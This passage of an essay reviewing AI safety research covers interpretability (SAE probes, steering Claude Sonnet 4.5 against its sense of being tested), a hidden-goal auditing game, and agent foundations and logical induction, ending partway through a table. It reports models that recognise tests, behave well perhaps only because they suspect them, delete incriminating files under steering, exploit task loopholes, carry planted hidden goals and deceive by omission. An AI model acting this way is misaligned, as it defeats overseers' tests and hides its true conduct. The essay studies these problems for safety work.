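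The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training prompts and on further prompts of the same kind, and 0.999 on the new kinds. A probe with a single SAE feature could not fit the training prompts. A probe with about 20 features could, and it did well on similar prompts but clearly worse on the new kinds. The researchers had predicted the opposite. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

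In another test, the researchers gave a linear probe the SAE's approximation of the model's activity instead of the activity itself. The probe's score fell by less than 0.001 on the training prompts but by 0.048 on the new kinds of prompts. The approximation had evidently lost information that mattered mainly on unfamiliar prompts.

The SAEs did help the researchers find a fault in their data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, and only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers removed this difference before the main comparison. Otherwise the linear probe, which they were comparing with the SAEs, might have learned it and done worse on new prompts. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) also used SAEs to find misleading patterns and poor data, but they report in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple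 methods gave similar results. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they write that promising results repeatedly fooled them, and that the advantage disappeared when they looked hard for a strong baseline.

Smith and colleagues didn't conclude that SAEs are useless. Harmful intent may be too vague a concept for a few features to capture, and Anthropic researchers had found a slight advantage for SAEs in detecting misuse of biology. Smith and colleagues gave more weight to the shortage of good results across many projects, including attempts to remove knowledge from models and to steer them. A later paper, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), also supports their doubts about the usual measure. It tested four designs on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of the four found only 7–9% of the features while accounting for about 71% of the variation in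 the data.

The DeepMind team responded by giving research on SAEs a lower priority. The finding changed how the laboratory spent its researchers' time, but not how it trained or released a model. Linear probes, the baseline, worked so well and took so little compute that Smith and colleagues thought companies could use them to monitor their most capable models for unsafe behavior.

### Why the team no longer aims at everything

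Google DeepMind gives two main reasons for the change, apart from the results of the new approach. Models now do things that researchers could once only speculate about, such as recognizing that they are being tested or exploiting loopholes in their tasks. Researchers can also train a model to have a known flaw and see whether a method finds it.

The other reason is disappointment. Larger SAEs kept finding new concepts in what smaller ones had missed, and their error showed no sign of disappearing. When researchers disable part of a network, other parts may compensate, which makes it hard to tell what the disabled part did. Models that reason at length and use software tools also spread a computation over many steps. The team suspects networks combine readable structure, which determines the main features of their behavior, with a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also matter for performance.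 It thinks the field's successes came from the readable part and that researchers have made little progress on the rest.

Greenblatt's 90% standard for explaining a model is therefore still far away. The team replies that interpretability can be useful without meeting that standard. It doesn't want ambitious work to stop, and its members disagree about how much there should be. It claims only that one more researcher would probably do more good on practical problems than on ambitious ones. The team answers "Maybe?" to the question of whether it is just giving up, and says it has given up on complete reverse engineering but not on making AGI go well.

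This comes close to accepting Segerie's argument that another method will usually do a given job better, since the DeepMind team will use a better method when there is one. But the team also says that much of its new work isn't mechanistic interpretability, so successes there can't simply count in favor of the older program. It argues that interpretability researchers have useful skills, such as working with a model's internals and investigating odd behavior in depth. That may justify keeping the researchers even if some of their original projects fail. However, the team admits that its scientific habits aren't unique to interpretability, so the argument is strongest for skills that depend on a model's internals.

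### The case for understanding everything

Gao compares ambitious interpretability to using a debugger, which lets programmers watch a program's internal state as it runs. Without one, they insert commands that print a few values, run the program and guess what happened. Each attempt reveals little, and they can go on believing something false. A debugger may show them at once that several of their assumptions were wrong. Gao expects interpretability to help in a similar way when two explanations of a model predict the same outward behavior, for instance that the model is secretly scheming or that it isn't.

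Gao also thinks understanding is more likely to stay useful as AI changes. Someone who knows why a safety method works has a better chance of predicting when it will fail. He says many pragmatic methods will definitely break at some point, and that their users are just hoping they last long enough.

Gao agrees with the DeepMind team that researchers need feedback, but he would measure the quality of explanations directly. Researchers could write down what activates a feature, replace the feature with a simulation based on that description, and see whether the model still performs as well. They could also test proposed circuits with causal scrubbing or a successor. The strictest tests Gao can think of give every existing method a score of exactly zero, so researchers have to start with weaker ones. He worries that researchers have little reason to move to harder tests, because the results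 will look no more impressive than before.

As evidence of progress, Gao compares his team's results with the circuit that lets GPT-2 small choose "Mary" over "John". As described in 2022, that circuit had more than two dozen attention heads, components that move information between words, each with 64 channels. His team now explains behaviors of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and uses a slightly stricter test. The comparison isn't quite fair, because his team trained new models that were easier to interpret, while the earlier researchers studied an existing one. Gao guesses that the method can be extended to existing models. He admits that it can't scale to the most capable ones, but hopes that it could lead to an interpretable GPT-1, from which researchers would learn how to make an interpretable GPT-2.

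One commenter on his post questioned whether the goal makes sense. The commenter argued that no person can hold all the detail in a large model, and that answering even one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere in the model that might change the answer. If the goal is only to give more reliable answers than other methods, the commenter saw little reason to call it ambitious instead of pragmatic. Another commenter defended the ambition because training against a simple detector favors models whose faults it misses. A method based on deeper understanding might be harder to evade and might let developers correct the cause of a fault. The first commenter still wanted ambitious research to continue, partly because it may apply to very different AI systems.

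Earlier in 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had described a more specific use in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He hoped for something like a medical scan that would reliably find lying, power-seeking and other problems in a model. Developers would scan the model, use training to correct any problems and scan again. He expected such checks to become a key part of how Anthropic tests and deploys its most capable models. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, although Amodei thought developing the full scan would take 5 to 10 years.

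Amodei's account covers all five links from a result to less harm, which Gao's doesn't try to do. But Amodei also wrote that a gap remained between theory and practical value. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and believed that even a small model might contain a billion concepts. He thought it was too early for governments to require scans, because it wasn't clear what companies should have to do.

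### When the score becomes the goal

In the comments on the DeepMind post, Ngo renewed his objection to choosing research by its expected uses. In 2026 a critic raised a different problem that would exist even if everyone chose sensible uses. Researchers can learn something true about a model or improve a score without doing the other. Studying a model's internals usually takes more time and computing than studying its outputs. If both kinds of work compete on the same score, the research on internals that survives will be whatever scored better than the work on outputs, whether or not it taught anyone how the model works.

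The critic's example was a tool that uses one language model to describe another's internal activity in ordinary words. Its developers admit that the describing model may infer things the activity doesn't contain. Such a tool could help an auditor pass a test while giving a false account of the other model's internal activity.

Google DeepMind had partly anticipated this objection. Its proxy tasks can test understanding, sometimes just by checking whether a prediction is correct. For instance, some of its researchers had claimed that a single direction in a model's activity controls whether it refuses harmful requests. If so, deleting that direction should make the model comply. This test yields a simple score, but a wrong account of refusal would probably fail it.

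The critic is more persuasive about methods that are useless now but may be needed later. If reading the chain of thought became too unreliable, for instance, a team that had dropped the alternatives would have to start again. To guard against this, the DeepMind team suggests imitating a future in which an AI's output is too advanced for people to judge. Researchers could show the current model's output only to a weaker model and not read it themselves. They could then test whether other methods work without the simple one, which might be unavailable in the future. But they can set up such a test only for a failure they have thought of.

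### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5

Both sides can learn from a test that Anthropic ran in 2025, before it released Claude Sonnet 4.5. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, Anthropic's published report on its testing of the model, describes a set of 100 prompts that gave the model opportunities to misbehave, for instance by deleting evidence against itself. The model never misbehaved, but in more than 80% of the cases it wrote that the situation looked like a test, so it may have behaved well only because it suspected it was being tested.

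To find out, Anthropic tried to weaken the model's internal representation of being tested. In one version, the researchers recorded the model's activity on a sentence describing a test and on a similar sentence describing an ordinary conversation. The difference between the two recordings, v, gave a rough direction for "this is a test". While the model processed the prompts, they subtracted a multiple of v from its activity x, giving x − αv. They also did this with SAE features that seemed related to tests or fake content.

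Every direction they tried made the model mention testing significantly less often. Some also made it misbehave in up to 8–9% of cases, though most did so in 1–5% or none. Ten random SAE features of the same strength produced no misbehavior, so the effect didn't come just from disturbing the model.

Google DeepMind describes the result as showing that the model was misaligned at a rate of roughly 8%. That is the highest rate from a set of steering directions, and Anthropic had adjusted the steering strength to maximize the effects without making the model incoherent. It is not an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in real use. The rate rose from zero to only a few percent on 50 prompts about sabotaging research, and stayed at zero on prompts about financial crime. Even under the most effective steering, the model did no worse than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved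 in about 11% of the original 100 cases without any steering.

It is also unclear what the steering changed. A direction meant to represent testing might also carry some information about ethics, although Anthropic thought this unlikely because the sentences used to derive it mentioned neither good nor bad behavior. In one transcript, the steered model deleted incriminating files without visibly considering whether it should. The steering may have removed the model's suspicion that it was being tested, or may just have made the model reason less well. The original good behavior also may not have been strategic, since recognizing a test might simply remind a model of its principles.

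For the DeepMind team, the case supports the simplest-method-first rule, because the best method was a direction from a single pair of prompts and the researchers needed only a partial understanding of the model. SAEs still helped the researchers find that a feature for "fake or suspicious content" had grown stronger during training, as Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* also reports. In longer conversations with an automated auditor, suppressing that feature was one of two interventions that increased several kinds of bad behavior. Anthropic researchers also began the project out of curiosity about what would happen if they steered the model toward thinking that it was in real use. Gao's side can point out that Anthropic doesn't know the mechanism behind the effect and hopes that circuit-finding methods will help explain it.

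This case reached three of the five links. Anthropic had a result and a usable method, and its staff used the method before release. The finding changed what the company could conclude from its alignment tests. Anthropic recommended more realistic tests and said that examining models' internals should become a standard part of safety checks before release. Outside testers had the same problem. According to Fortune (2025), Apollo Research couldn't rule out that the model's low rates of deception came partly from its awareness of being tested.

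There is no sign that the finding changed the release. Anthropic chose to release the model under the third level of its safety standards based on tests of dangerous capabilities, such as helping with weapons. Those tests had thresholds to guide the decision, but the steering test had none, so nobody outside the company can tell whether a rate of 30% would have delayed the release.

### An audit with a planted problem

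In another experiment from 2025, Anthropic tested whether auditors could find a problem they knew nothing about. A "red team" trained a model to have a hidden goal, and several "blue teams" tried to work out what was wrong with it. Amodei gives exploiting a loophole in a task as an example of such a problem. More than one blue team succeeded, and some used interpretability tools productively.

In this design, the organizers know the right answer, so they can tell when the auditors have missed something. Google DeepMind considers it a good proxy task because it tests whether researchers can understand what is going on inside a model.

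The auditors received a set of training documents, a small fraction of which were obviously suspicious. Some of their solutions therefore amounted to a sophisticated search for text by its meaning, and a plain search by meaning was also a good baseline. If a dangerous goal arose by accident, there might be no such documents to find. The DeepMind team found it highly unclear whether the approach would work on a real case, but it still thought the experiment had taught researchers something about finding hidden goals.

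The audit reached the second link, showing that a method worked under favorable conditions. The blue teams were practicing work that a future user would do, on a model that existed only for the exercise, so there was no release decision to change.

### System cards after Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic kept using these methods. In a later system card, it again suppressed a model's internal signs of evaluation awareness, and it also monitored the model's features to investigate cases in which the model had deceived someone by omitting information. A summary of the 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, *Section 4b*, lists analyses of that model's internals among the alignment tests. Here too, a developer used the methods on its own model, which is the third link.

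Google DeepMind made the same link more simply. While preparing the safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, its interpretability team read transcripts from the model's training and found some awareness of being tested, as well as odd behavior such as apparent frustration. This was useful safety work, but the team did it by reading what the model wrote, so it is weak evidence about the value of examining the model's internals.

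The newest case is the mid-2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic reports that the model mentions being in a test significantly more often than earlier models did. More importantly, its internal representations appear largely to distinguish tests from real use. This makes every good score in the card somewhat less reassuring, since the model could in principle behave well only when it recognizes a test. Anthropic found that this awareness had so far had only modest effects on behavior, but considered the trend worth watching closely. Anthropic is not known to have delayed or restricted the model because of this finding.

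## Agent foundations: the charge of irrelevance and the defence

Interpretability researchers can try a method on a real model and see whether it helps. Researchers in agent foundations mostly produce definitions and theorems about idealized agents, so they have no such check. The technical agenda of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) nonetheless argued that foundational research would make it easier to develop aligned systems in the future. Many of the problems that MIRI thought researchers could already work on concerned "highly reliable agent designs" (HRAD), meaning designs for agents that would reason well and behave as intended even in situations their programmers never foresaw.

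HRAD researchers ask, for example, how an agent should learn about a world that contains the agent itself, or how it should choose when others can predict its choice. They also ask how an agent should judge mathematical claims it has no time to check, and how it could trust a far more powerful successor without simulating it.

### A funder's verdict

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, reviewed this work before deciding how much money to give MIRI. MIRI picked five results from the previous 18 months that it considered especially good. Open Philanthropy had four technical advisors: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and two advocates of interpretability, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei. It also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, one of its program officers, spent about 100 hours trying to understand how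 the agenda would make advanced AI safer.

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress. It also concluded, particularly tentatively, that the agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research it might fund. Most reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. One paper, on a theorem prover that can reason about itself, did impress its outside reviewer.

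The advisors also considered whether the work was relevant, and they generally didn't think solving MIRI's problems would be crucial for reducing risk. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if AI transformed the world within 20 years through deep learning, the training of large neural networks. Ten years later, that scenario looks likely, since the most capable systems are all products of deep learning.

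MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress, because they lacked time for enough discussion. If MIRI was right, the poor reviews are weak evidence about the research. But a funder then has little evidence for judging the research, and Open Philanthropy saw no compelling alternative to asking reviewers.

The funder considered giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years but gave it $500,000. Most of its reasons for making the grant had little to do with the theorems. It was unsure of its assessment, and it thought MIRI brought more technical people into the field. It also credited MIRI with explaining early why it might be hard to give AI the right values. The last two reasons fit Dafoe's argument that much of a field's value lies outside its research products.

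A year later, Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support* (2017) announced a larger grant of $3.75 million over three years. In the meantime, a leading machine learning researcher had given a very favorable review of logical induction, one of the five results.

### Dewey's estimate

Dewey explained his own doubts in *My current thoughts on MIRI’s “highly reliable agent design” work* (2017). He began with the best case he could make for the program after many conversations with MIRI. On this argument, people may be unable to intervene once an AI system becomes capable enough. If its designers have no satisfying account of how it should reason and decide, they will probably make many mistakes, and even minor ones could be catastrophic. They should therefore work out that account first.

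Dewey agreed with much of this. He thought the existing theories were unsatisfying, and that people should be very worried about an advanced system if nobody could describe what it was doing. But he doubted that HRAD would provide the description, and he put numbers on his doubts:

| Claim | Dewey's probability |
|---|---|
| HRAD's formal theories will apply to early advanced AI | about 25% |
| A mature HRAD would significantly help researchers build aligned AI, if they had done little other alignment research | about 20% |
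| Other alignment research is more promising | about 75% |
| A mature HRAD would significantly help, given reasonable amounts of other research | about 10% |

His figure was 25% because he knew of no case in which anyone had used a complete set of axioms for an AI system to predict, explain or fix a problem in it. The closest attempts were Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that considers every computable hypothesis, and AIXI, an ideal agent that uses it. Neither seemed applicable to real AI, although two accomplished machine learning researchers told him that AIXI had inspired their work. A neural network that predicts its next input could in theory be described as an approximation to Solomonoff induction, but that description might not help anyone understand how the network works or how it might fail.

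Dewey also counted it against HRAD that few AI researchers supported it. He considered whether they had misunderstood it, since few philosophers had taken up MIRI's decision theory even though he thought it was a significant advance in philosophy. But a few philosophers who had studied the decision theory seriously thought well of it, and he knew of no similar group for the rest of HRAD.

He preferred instead to train AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. A very harmful decision would then have to come from a series of steps that people had endorsed. One commenter objected that this approach, which Christiano had developed, looked better only because fewer people had criticized it. Christiano answered that it was easier to criticize because it was more concrete, since he was already writing code. He also expected its main problems to come up in MIRI's approach.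 Ideal predictors have reliability problems much like those of machine learning, and he thought researchers should focus on the difficulties that both approaches share.

Dewey's 10% estimate is conditional on HRAD having already reached a high level of maturity. If the chance of that happening in time were 30% (an invented figure), the chance of significant help would be 3%. He still wanted to fund some of the work, on about the scale of MIRI at the time, because hardly anyone else would. A commenter thought that a 10% chance of being instrumental in avoiding catastrophe was enough reason to employ everybody available. People could therefore accept Dewey's estimate of relevance and still disagree about how much money the program should get.

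### Whether intelligence has a precise theory

Dewey's first number depends partly on what intelligence is like. Ngo introduced the phrase "realism about rationality" in September 2018 for the belief that reasoning has a simple and powerful theory, according to *Something like realism about rationality* on Issa Rice's wiki. Ngo contrasted momentum with evolutionary fitness. Momentum is mass times velocity, and physicists can prove things about it. Biologists need the idea of fitness, but nobody can write a short equation for a particular animal's fitness, because it depends on the whole animal and its surroundings. Ngo thought intelligence was more like fitness, since it is messy in people and in neural networks. He associated MIRI with the opposite view.

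Abram Demski, who worked at MIRI, replied that he was closer to the fitness view himself and that the distinction mattered little. Biologists cannot calculate an animal's fitness from a short formula, but they still need the theory of evolution. He wanted to find an equivalent theory for agents.

Shah answered that the theory would have to be precise to be useful. Engineers can build a search engine on logic gates without thinking about the gates, because the gates almost always behave exactly as described. A rough theory supports only conclusions close to its own subject. For example, doctors can conclude from the theory of evolution that overusing antibiotics will breed resistant bacteria. Rice's *Plausible cases for HRAD work* (2020) describes HRAD as two steps away from its target, since its results would first have to apply to machine learning and then to the advanced AI that machine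 learning produces. Shah was more optimistic about rough ideas that directly concern existing AI systems.

Demski also pointed out that computer security experts don't rely on predicting exactly what an attacker will do. They look for an argument with few assumptions, each very likely to be true. Shah replied that these assumptions must be about the system people actually build. Meeting that requirement seems to me the more serious difficulty.

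A short list of likely assumptions about an ideal agent gives a developer no assurance about a trained network until someone shows that the network meets them.

Ngo later came to hold a view close to the realism he had criticized. In *What just happened?* (August 2026), he argues that a "pragmatic" style of alignment research helped the three leading AI companies advance capabilities in the name of safety. Open Philanthropy's intuition in 2016 was that safety research works best when it stays close to cutting-edge machine learning. If Ngo is right, that closeness also helped advance capabilities, which makes agent foundations look better by comparison, though it still lacks the same steps between its theorems and a decision.

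### What logical induction proves

Logical induction, probably MIRI's best-known technical result, deals with claims that logic settles but that nobody has had time to check. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) gives the example of whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Ordinary probability theory allows no uncertainty about this, because it requires that if A implies B, B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, that is a logical truth, and any statement implies a logical truth, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. A perfect reasoner must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

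Garrabrant and colleagues instead treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. On day n, the reasoner gives each sentence φ a price Pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1. A share in φ pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. A slow theorem prover keeps adding to a list of proven sentences. Traders are computer programs that buy and sell at the reasoner's prices, and each trader's running time must be polynomial in n.

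A trader exploits the market if the possible value of its holdings grows without limit while its possible losses stay limited. A *logical inductor* is a computable sequence of prices that no such trader can exploit.

Suppose there is no quick way to predict late digits of π, and the reasoner keeps pricing "the nth digit is a 7" at 30 cents. A trader could sell one share for each digit. It would collect 30 cents every time and pay out $1 about a tenth of the time, for an average profit of 20 cents. After 1,000 digits it would have made about $200, and it could go on forever. A reasoner that no trader can exploit must therefore learn to price these sentences at about 10 cents. The price of each sentence must also settle eventually, because if it kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high without end.

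The main theorem is that a logical inductor exists for any such theorem prover, and that a computer can calculate its prices. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter version of the paper, lists twelve properties that people had wanted in a good reasoner about logic. Garrabrant and colleagues designed logical inductors to have only two of them, being computable and hard to exploit, and the other ten followed. For example, a logical inductor has beliefs that are consistent in the limit, learns what it believes, and trusts its future beliefs more than its present ones.

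### What it leaves open

Most of these guarantees concern the limit as n goes to infinity. In the π example, the theorem guarantees that the price approaches 0.1. The price will eventually stay within any margin of error, however small, but the day when this begins may be absurdly far off. The definition puts no limit on the delay. If someone replaces a logical inductor's prices with nonsense for the first billion days, it still counts as a logical inductor, because only the infinite remainder matters.

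Garrabrant and colleagues say that their algorithm has poor convergence bounds and uses resources inefficiently. It also doesn't make decisions, even about what to think about next. They call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". MIRI's announcement of the result, *New paper* (2016), also describes the algorithm as theoretical.

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) later addressed one of these gaps by adding choice to the theory. It defines rationality for agents that face a series of decisions, such as bets on digits of π or games against other agents. Roughly, such an agent must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those whose predictions of high reward prove accurate. But a requirement to test "infinitely often" gives no more assurance about a particular day than the earlier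 theory did.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that logical induction also gives neither an upper limit on what a reasoner with limited computing power can do nor a useful estimate of how much computing it would need for a particular task. A theory that gave both could be valuable, because developers would not need to run a machine learning experiment if the theory already predicted the outcome.

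### From the theorem to a trained model

Andrew Critch, one of the paper's authors, expected other approaches to alignment to run into logical uncertainty eventually. His 2016 slides, *Logical Induction*, propose using the theory to ask new questions about alignment. To apply to a trained model, the theory would need at least a version with finite guarantees, such as a theorem that a model's errors of a certain kind stay below a certain size after a certain amount of training. Somebody would then have to show that real training meets the theorem's conditions, and nothing in the way developers train language models obviously meets them.

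A more modest option would be to use the idea of a trader as a test. Researchers could ask a model for its probabilities on thousands of mathematical claims, treat them as prices, and see whether simple betting programs make money. If a program earned 20 cents a share on the digits of π, the model's probabilities would have failed to reflect a pattern. But researchers could find the same fault with an ordinary calibration test, by checking how often claims assigned a 30% probability turn out to be true. Logical induction would be useful here only if it revealed faults that ordinary tests miss. The developer would also need to know which of those faults make a model unsafe to release.

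Dewey suggested something similar in the comments on his post. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, has to estimate the results of calculations too long to finish, which is a form of logical uncertainty. He wondered whether HRAD could explain how such systems might fail. He had written that attempts to use this kind of theory on real AI systems would be very informative, and were the most likely way to make him more confident in the research program.

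### The defence that theory removes confusion

Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, replied to Dewey that MIRI didn't choose its problems by imagining a specific disaster for each. MIRI studied logical uncertainty because any system that reasons realistically about the world will have to deal with it. He expected that people would need a broad understanding of how a system reasons to make sure it pursues its operators' goals.

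Soares was especially concerned about early design decisions that are hard to reverse. His example was the C programming language, whose designers in the early 1970s chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. Decades later, that choice was still a major source of security holes. He thought designers without the right theory would have to rely more on guesswork for key decisions, and that it would be hard to improvise a solution late in development. He did not think advanced AI would need to be free of bugs or proven safe.

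In 2018 Soares called the aim of this work "deconfusion", which roughly means becoming able to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense by accident. One example of such nonsense is the idea that people could always just unplug a dangerous AI. Shah agreed that clearing up that mistake was important, but noted that it was a mistake about AI safety itself, while most HRAD work was further from that subject.

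Dewey asked for examples of failures that HRAD would help prevent. In the follow-up, MIRI's side named several, such as a system that misleads its programmers because their false beliefs help it reach its goal, but added that there was usually no simple match between an open problem and a failure. They argued that understanding how an agent should reason about actions it doesn't take, for instance, would help researchers understand the first advanced systems better in general, and so deal more easily with deception, unstable goals and other problems.

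Basic science could plausibly help in this way, but it is hard to check whether it does. If a theorem's defenders claim only that it will improve people's thinking about many problems at once, critics can't fairly ask whether it prevented deception. They could more fairly ask for a case in which someone who knew the theory designed or judged a real system differently.

Kaj Sotala, another commenter, suggested what such a case might look like by comparing HRAD to temporal logic. Programs that run several processes at once often fail because two processes change the same data, or because each waits for the other forever. Engineers use temporal logic to state exactly what they want, for example that any process that requests a resource will eventually get it. The logic doesn't cover many aspects of the program, such as its speed or appearance, but engineers can use it to design and check one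 important part. HRAD might similarly help designers specify part of an AI system. The comparison works best for programs that people write. With a trained network, developers would also need a way to tell whether it satisfies the specification, which probably requires interpretability.

### Definitions that survive optimization

John Wentworth, an independent researcher, gave a more specific defence in his 2022 essay "Why Agent Foundations? An Overly Abstract Explanation". When people tell a powerful optimizer to maximize a measurable stand-in for what they want, it tends to find ways to score well without giving them what they want. Wentworth argues that this can be avoided, because for some concepts people have found a mathematical definition accurate enough to still match the concept under heavy optimization. He calls such a definition the concept's "true name", and hopes that agent foundations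 will find true names for the concepts that alignment depends on, such as human values.

His example of a true name is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Correlation is a weaker measure. Let X be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let Y = X². The correlation between X and Y is zero, although anyone who sees that Y is 0 knows that X is 0 too. Their mutual information is about 0.92 bits. A system rewarded for keeping X secret could therefore reduce the correlation to zero and still leak most of the secret through Y. It couldn't do this if the reward required zero mutual information, because Y would then reveal nothing about X.

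Wentworth's argument gives theory a clear purpose, which is to supply better definitions that developers could train or test systems against. It also shows why a nearly right definition might not be enough. But mutual information applies to quantities people can already write down. A developer with a perfect definition of a goal or a value would still have to find goals or values in a network or measure them during training. The argument is also weaker where developers don't optimize very hard, because an imperfect measure may then be good enough.

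### The comparison with the theory of computation

In *Agent foundations*, Altair (2025) answers people who ask the field for experiments. He says he spends his time reading mathematics, thinking, and trying to state and prove theorems. He cannot experiment on powerful agents because they don't exist yet, and he thinks building one to learn from it would be far too dangerous. He doesn't think existing models show the phenomenon he wants to understand. In his view, researchers already have enough information about agents but don't understand it.

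Altair compares the field to the theory of computation. Without running experiments, Alan Turing worked out what a machine can compute, and the theory applies whatever the machine is made of. People also designed programming languages capable of any computation before they built computers capable of it. Altair hopes researchers will likewise find the right mathematical concept of an agent, and then prove things about agents that haven't been built.

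The longest reply to his post, from an anonymous commenter, disputes this on several points. The commenter argues that even if powerful agents don't exist, the theory can be checked against people and against AI models that are somewhat intelligent, somewhat agentic and easy to test. If it offers no insight into either, the commenter sees no reason to trust it about the first dangerous AI. The commenter also quotes Soares's own prediction that the first minds people make will be a "terrible spaghetti-code mess" with no clearly separate goal. A theory of agents that do have clearly separate goals might not describe such a mind.

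The commenter also doubts that computation is a typical example. Computation turned out to have a simple and elegant theory, but people have failed to find one for many other ideas that seem intuitively clear. People also needed experience with real machines to learn when the theory of computation is useful. For example, a proof that an algorithm runs in polynomial time does not help an engineer if the constants are so large that the algorithm never finishes in practice.

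Another commenter, aysja, replied that many of the most important scientific concepts came from mathematical or philosophical thought, and that most experiments lead nowhere either. The critic answered that scientists later tested those ideas against the world. Whether or not past successes of this kind justify patience, the critic's demand is reasonable here even for someone who accepts Altair's comparison, because Altair's path depends on whether the AI systems that matter are agents as the theory defines them. People resemble ideal agents only in some respects, and the same may be true of AI models. Researchers can begin to study this with existing models, and a developer would need the answer before using any theorem.

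### Where the two sides part

In *Plausible cases for HRAD work*, Rice tries to find out what the two sides actually disagree about, and distinguishes three versions of the path that HRAD's supporters might have in mind.

| How the research would help | What kind of theory it needs | Where a critic may object |
|---|---|---|
| Developers become less confused about reasoning, and so find and avoid more problems | A rough one is enough | Rough ideas won't carry over to advanced AI, or other research would clear up more |
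| People can build an agent that they understand from the ground up, and use it to predict roughly what other agents will do | A precise one | There may be no such theory, or it may not help align the AI that people build |
| People can take any agent, including a trained network, and predict its behavior | A precise one that covers every kind of agent | There may be no such theory |

Rice thought that MIRI mostly argued for the first two versions, and that some critics may have been attacking the third. One commenter thought the third would need at least some restrictions on the agent's design, since no procedure can predict every possible program. Another called the third version the main aim of their own work and expected the problem to be solvable.

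The objections to the first version seem the hardest to settle. Supporters don't need a precise theory for it, so showing that intelligence is messy doesn't refute them. But Shah's point about distance then applies in full, because a rough idea has to pass through machine learning before it reaches the systems that matter. A critic who had argued against HRAD said that they, too, were very excited about removing confusion, but didn't expect precise mathematics to achieve it and would have preferred more use of cognitive science.

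One commenter thought Rice had asked too much of HRAD by treating it as a complete path. In the commenter's view, researchers could start from the work that mainstream AI companies will do anyway and ask what else an aligned system needs. HRAD might be part of that, and worth doing first because nobody else will do it. This is a better argument for a neglected field than a claim that its theorems will be enough. Still, someone has to show that HRAD is part of what is missing, and Dewey was unconvinced that it is.

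Another commenter, with a separate theoretical program, described three more concrete goals. The best would be a mathematical definition of alignment and a practical algorithm that provably satisfies it. Failing that, researchers could prove that an impractical algorithm is aligned, then argue that a practical one resembles it closely enough. Q-learning, in which a program learns the value of its actions through trial and error, is a precedent. Researchers have proved that the basic version eventually finds the right values. Deep Q-learning, which uses a neural network, had no such guarantee, but its designers modeled it on the basic version. The least ambitious goal would be to understand every possible type of failure well enough to argue informally that a particular algorithm avoids them all.

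Shah was more optimistic about these plans than about HRAD because they all concern the system that people eventually build. This suggests he and MIRI disagreed less about the value of theory than about how directly it has to address a real system.

### MIRI's change of strategy

In January 2024, MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research. It had come to think that alignment research was very unlikely to advance fast enough to prevent a catastrophe, and it wanted governments to agree to halt progress toward AI smarter than people. Later that year, it parted ways with its agent foundations team.

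MIRI's stated reason was lack of time. It had become more pessimistic that technical work would succeed unless policy gave the field longer, which implies that the work might still be useful with more time. That doesn't concede that the theory is irrelevant, but lateness and irrelevance are hard to separate here. A theory for agents that people design from understood principles may be late partly because companies chose to train large networks instead. A few more years would not help much if companies kept using methods the theory didn't apply to. MIRI's position is consistent, since the halt it wants might also give people a chance to build AI differently. But a funder who expects no halt has less reason to support the research than MIRI's explanation might suggest.

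Altair's group, Dovetail, still works on the mathematics of agents, and a newer effort, Resolution, plans to apply agent foundations to present models. Altair particularly wants to find the right concepts for powerful optimizers that don't rapidly improve themselves out of control, and for corrigible agents, which let people correct them. He expects that proving theorems about both kinds of system will help people build safe optimizers. He also thinks the field needs far more researchers, perhaps as many as cosmology or nuclear physics had.

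Altair's account does include something a developer could eventually use, a design for an AI that accepts correction. It doesn't explain how the theorems would become a training method, or why a company would adopt a safer design if it performed worse. The definition of corrigibility may be the best place to look for progress, because developers already want models that accept correction and can test for this. If developers could learn from a theorem which training methods would make that behavior last as models become more capable, they would have a reason to train differently.

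## Singular learning theory: what it explains and what it could change

Singular learning theory (SLT) is about how models learn from data, so it is a more natural place than agent foundations to look for a theorem developers could use to decide how to train models. Its best-known formula compares the solutions a network could reach from the same data. Critics mostly accept the mathematics but doubt that it explains much about real networks, or that anyone will be able to use it.

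### The free energy formula

A network can usually fit its training data in many ways. SLT describes how much of a Bayesian learner's belief ends up near each solution after n examples. That amount is proportional to e^(−F), where F is the solution's free energy, a term from physics, so a lower F means more belief. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, give Watanabe's formula for F when n is large. Without its smaller terms, it is

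F ≈ nL + λ log n.

L is the loss, or average error per example, at the solution, so nL is the total error on the data. The learning coefficient, λ, measures how precisely the learner must set the weights to stay close to the solution. The logarithm is natural. When n goes from a thousand to a million, the first term becomes a thousand times larger, but the second only doubles.

Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.010 and λ = 50, while solution B has a loss of 0.012 and λ = 20. A makes smaller errors but needs more precise weights.

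| Examples seen | F for A | F for B | The learner favors |
|---|---|---|---|
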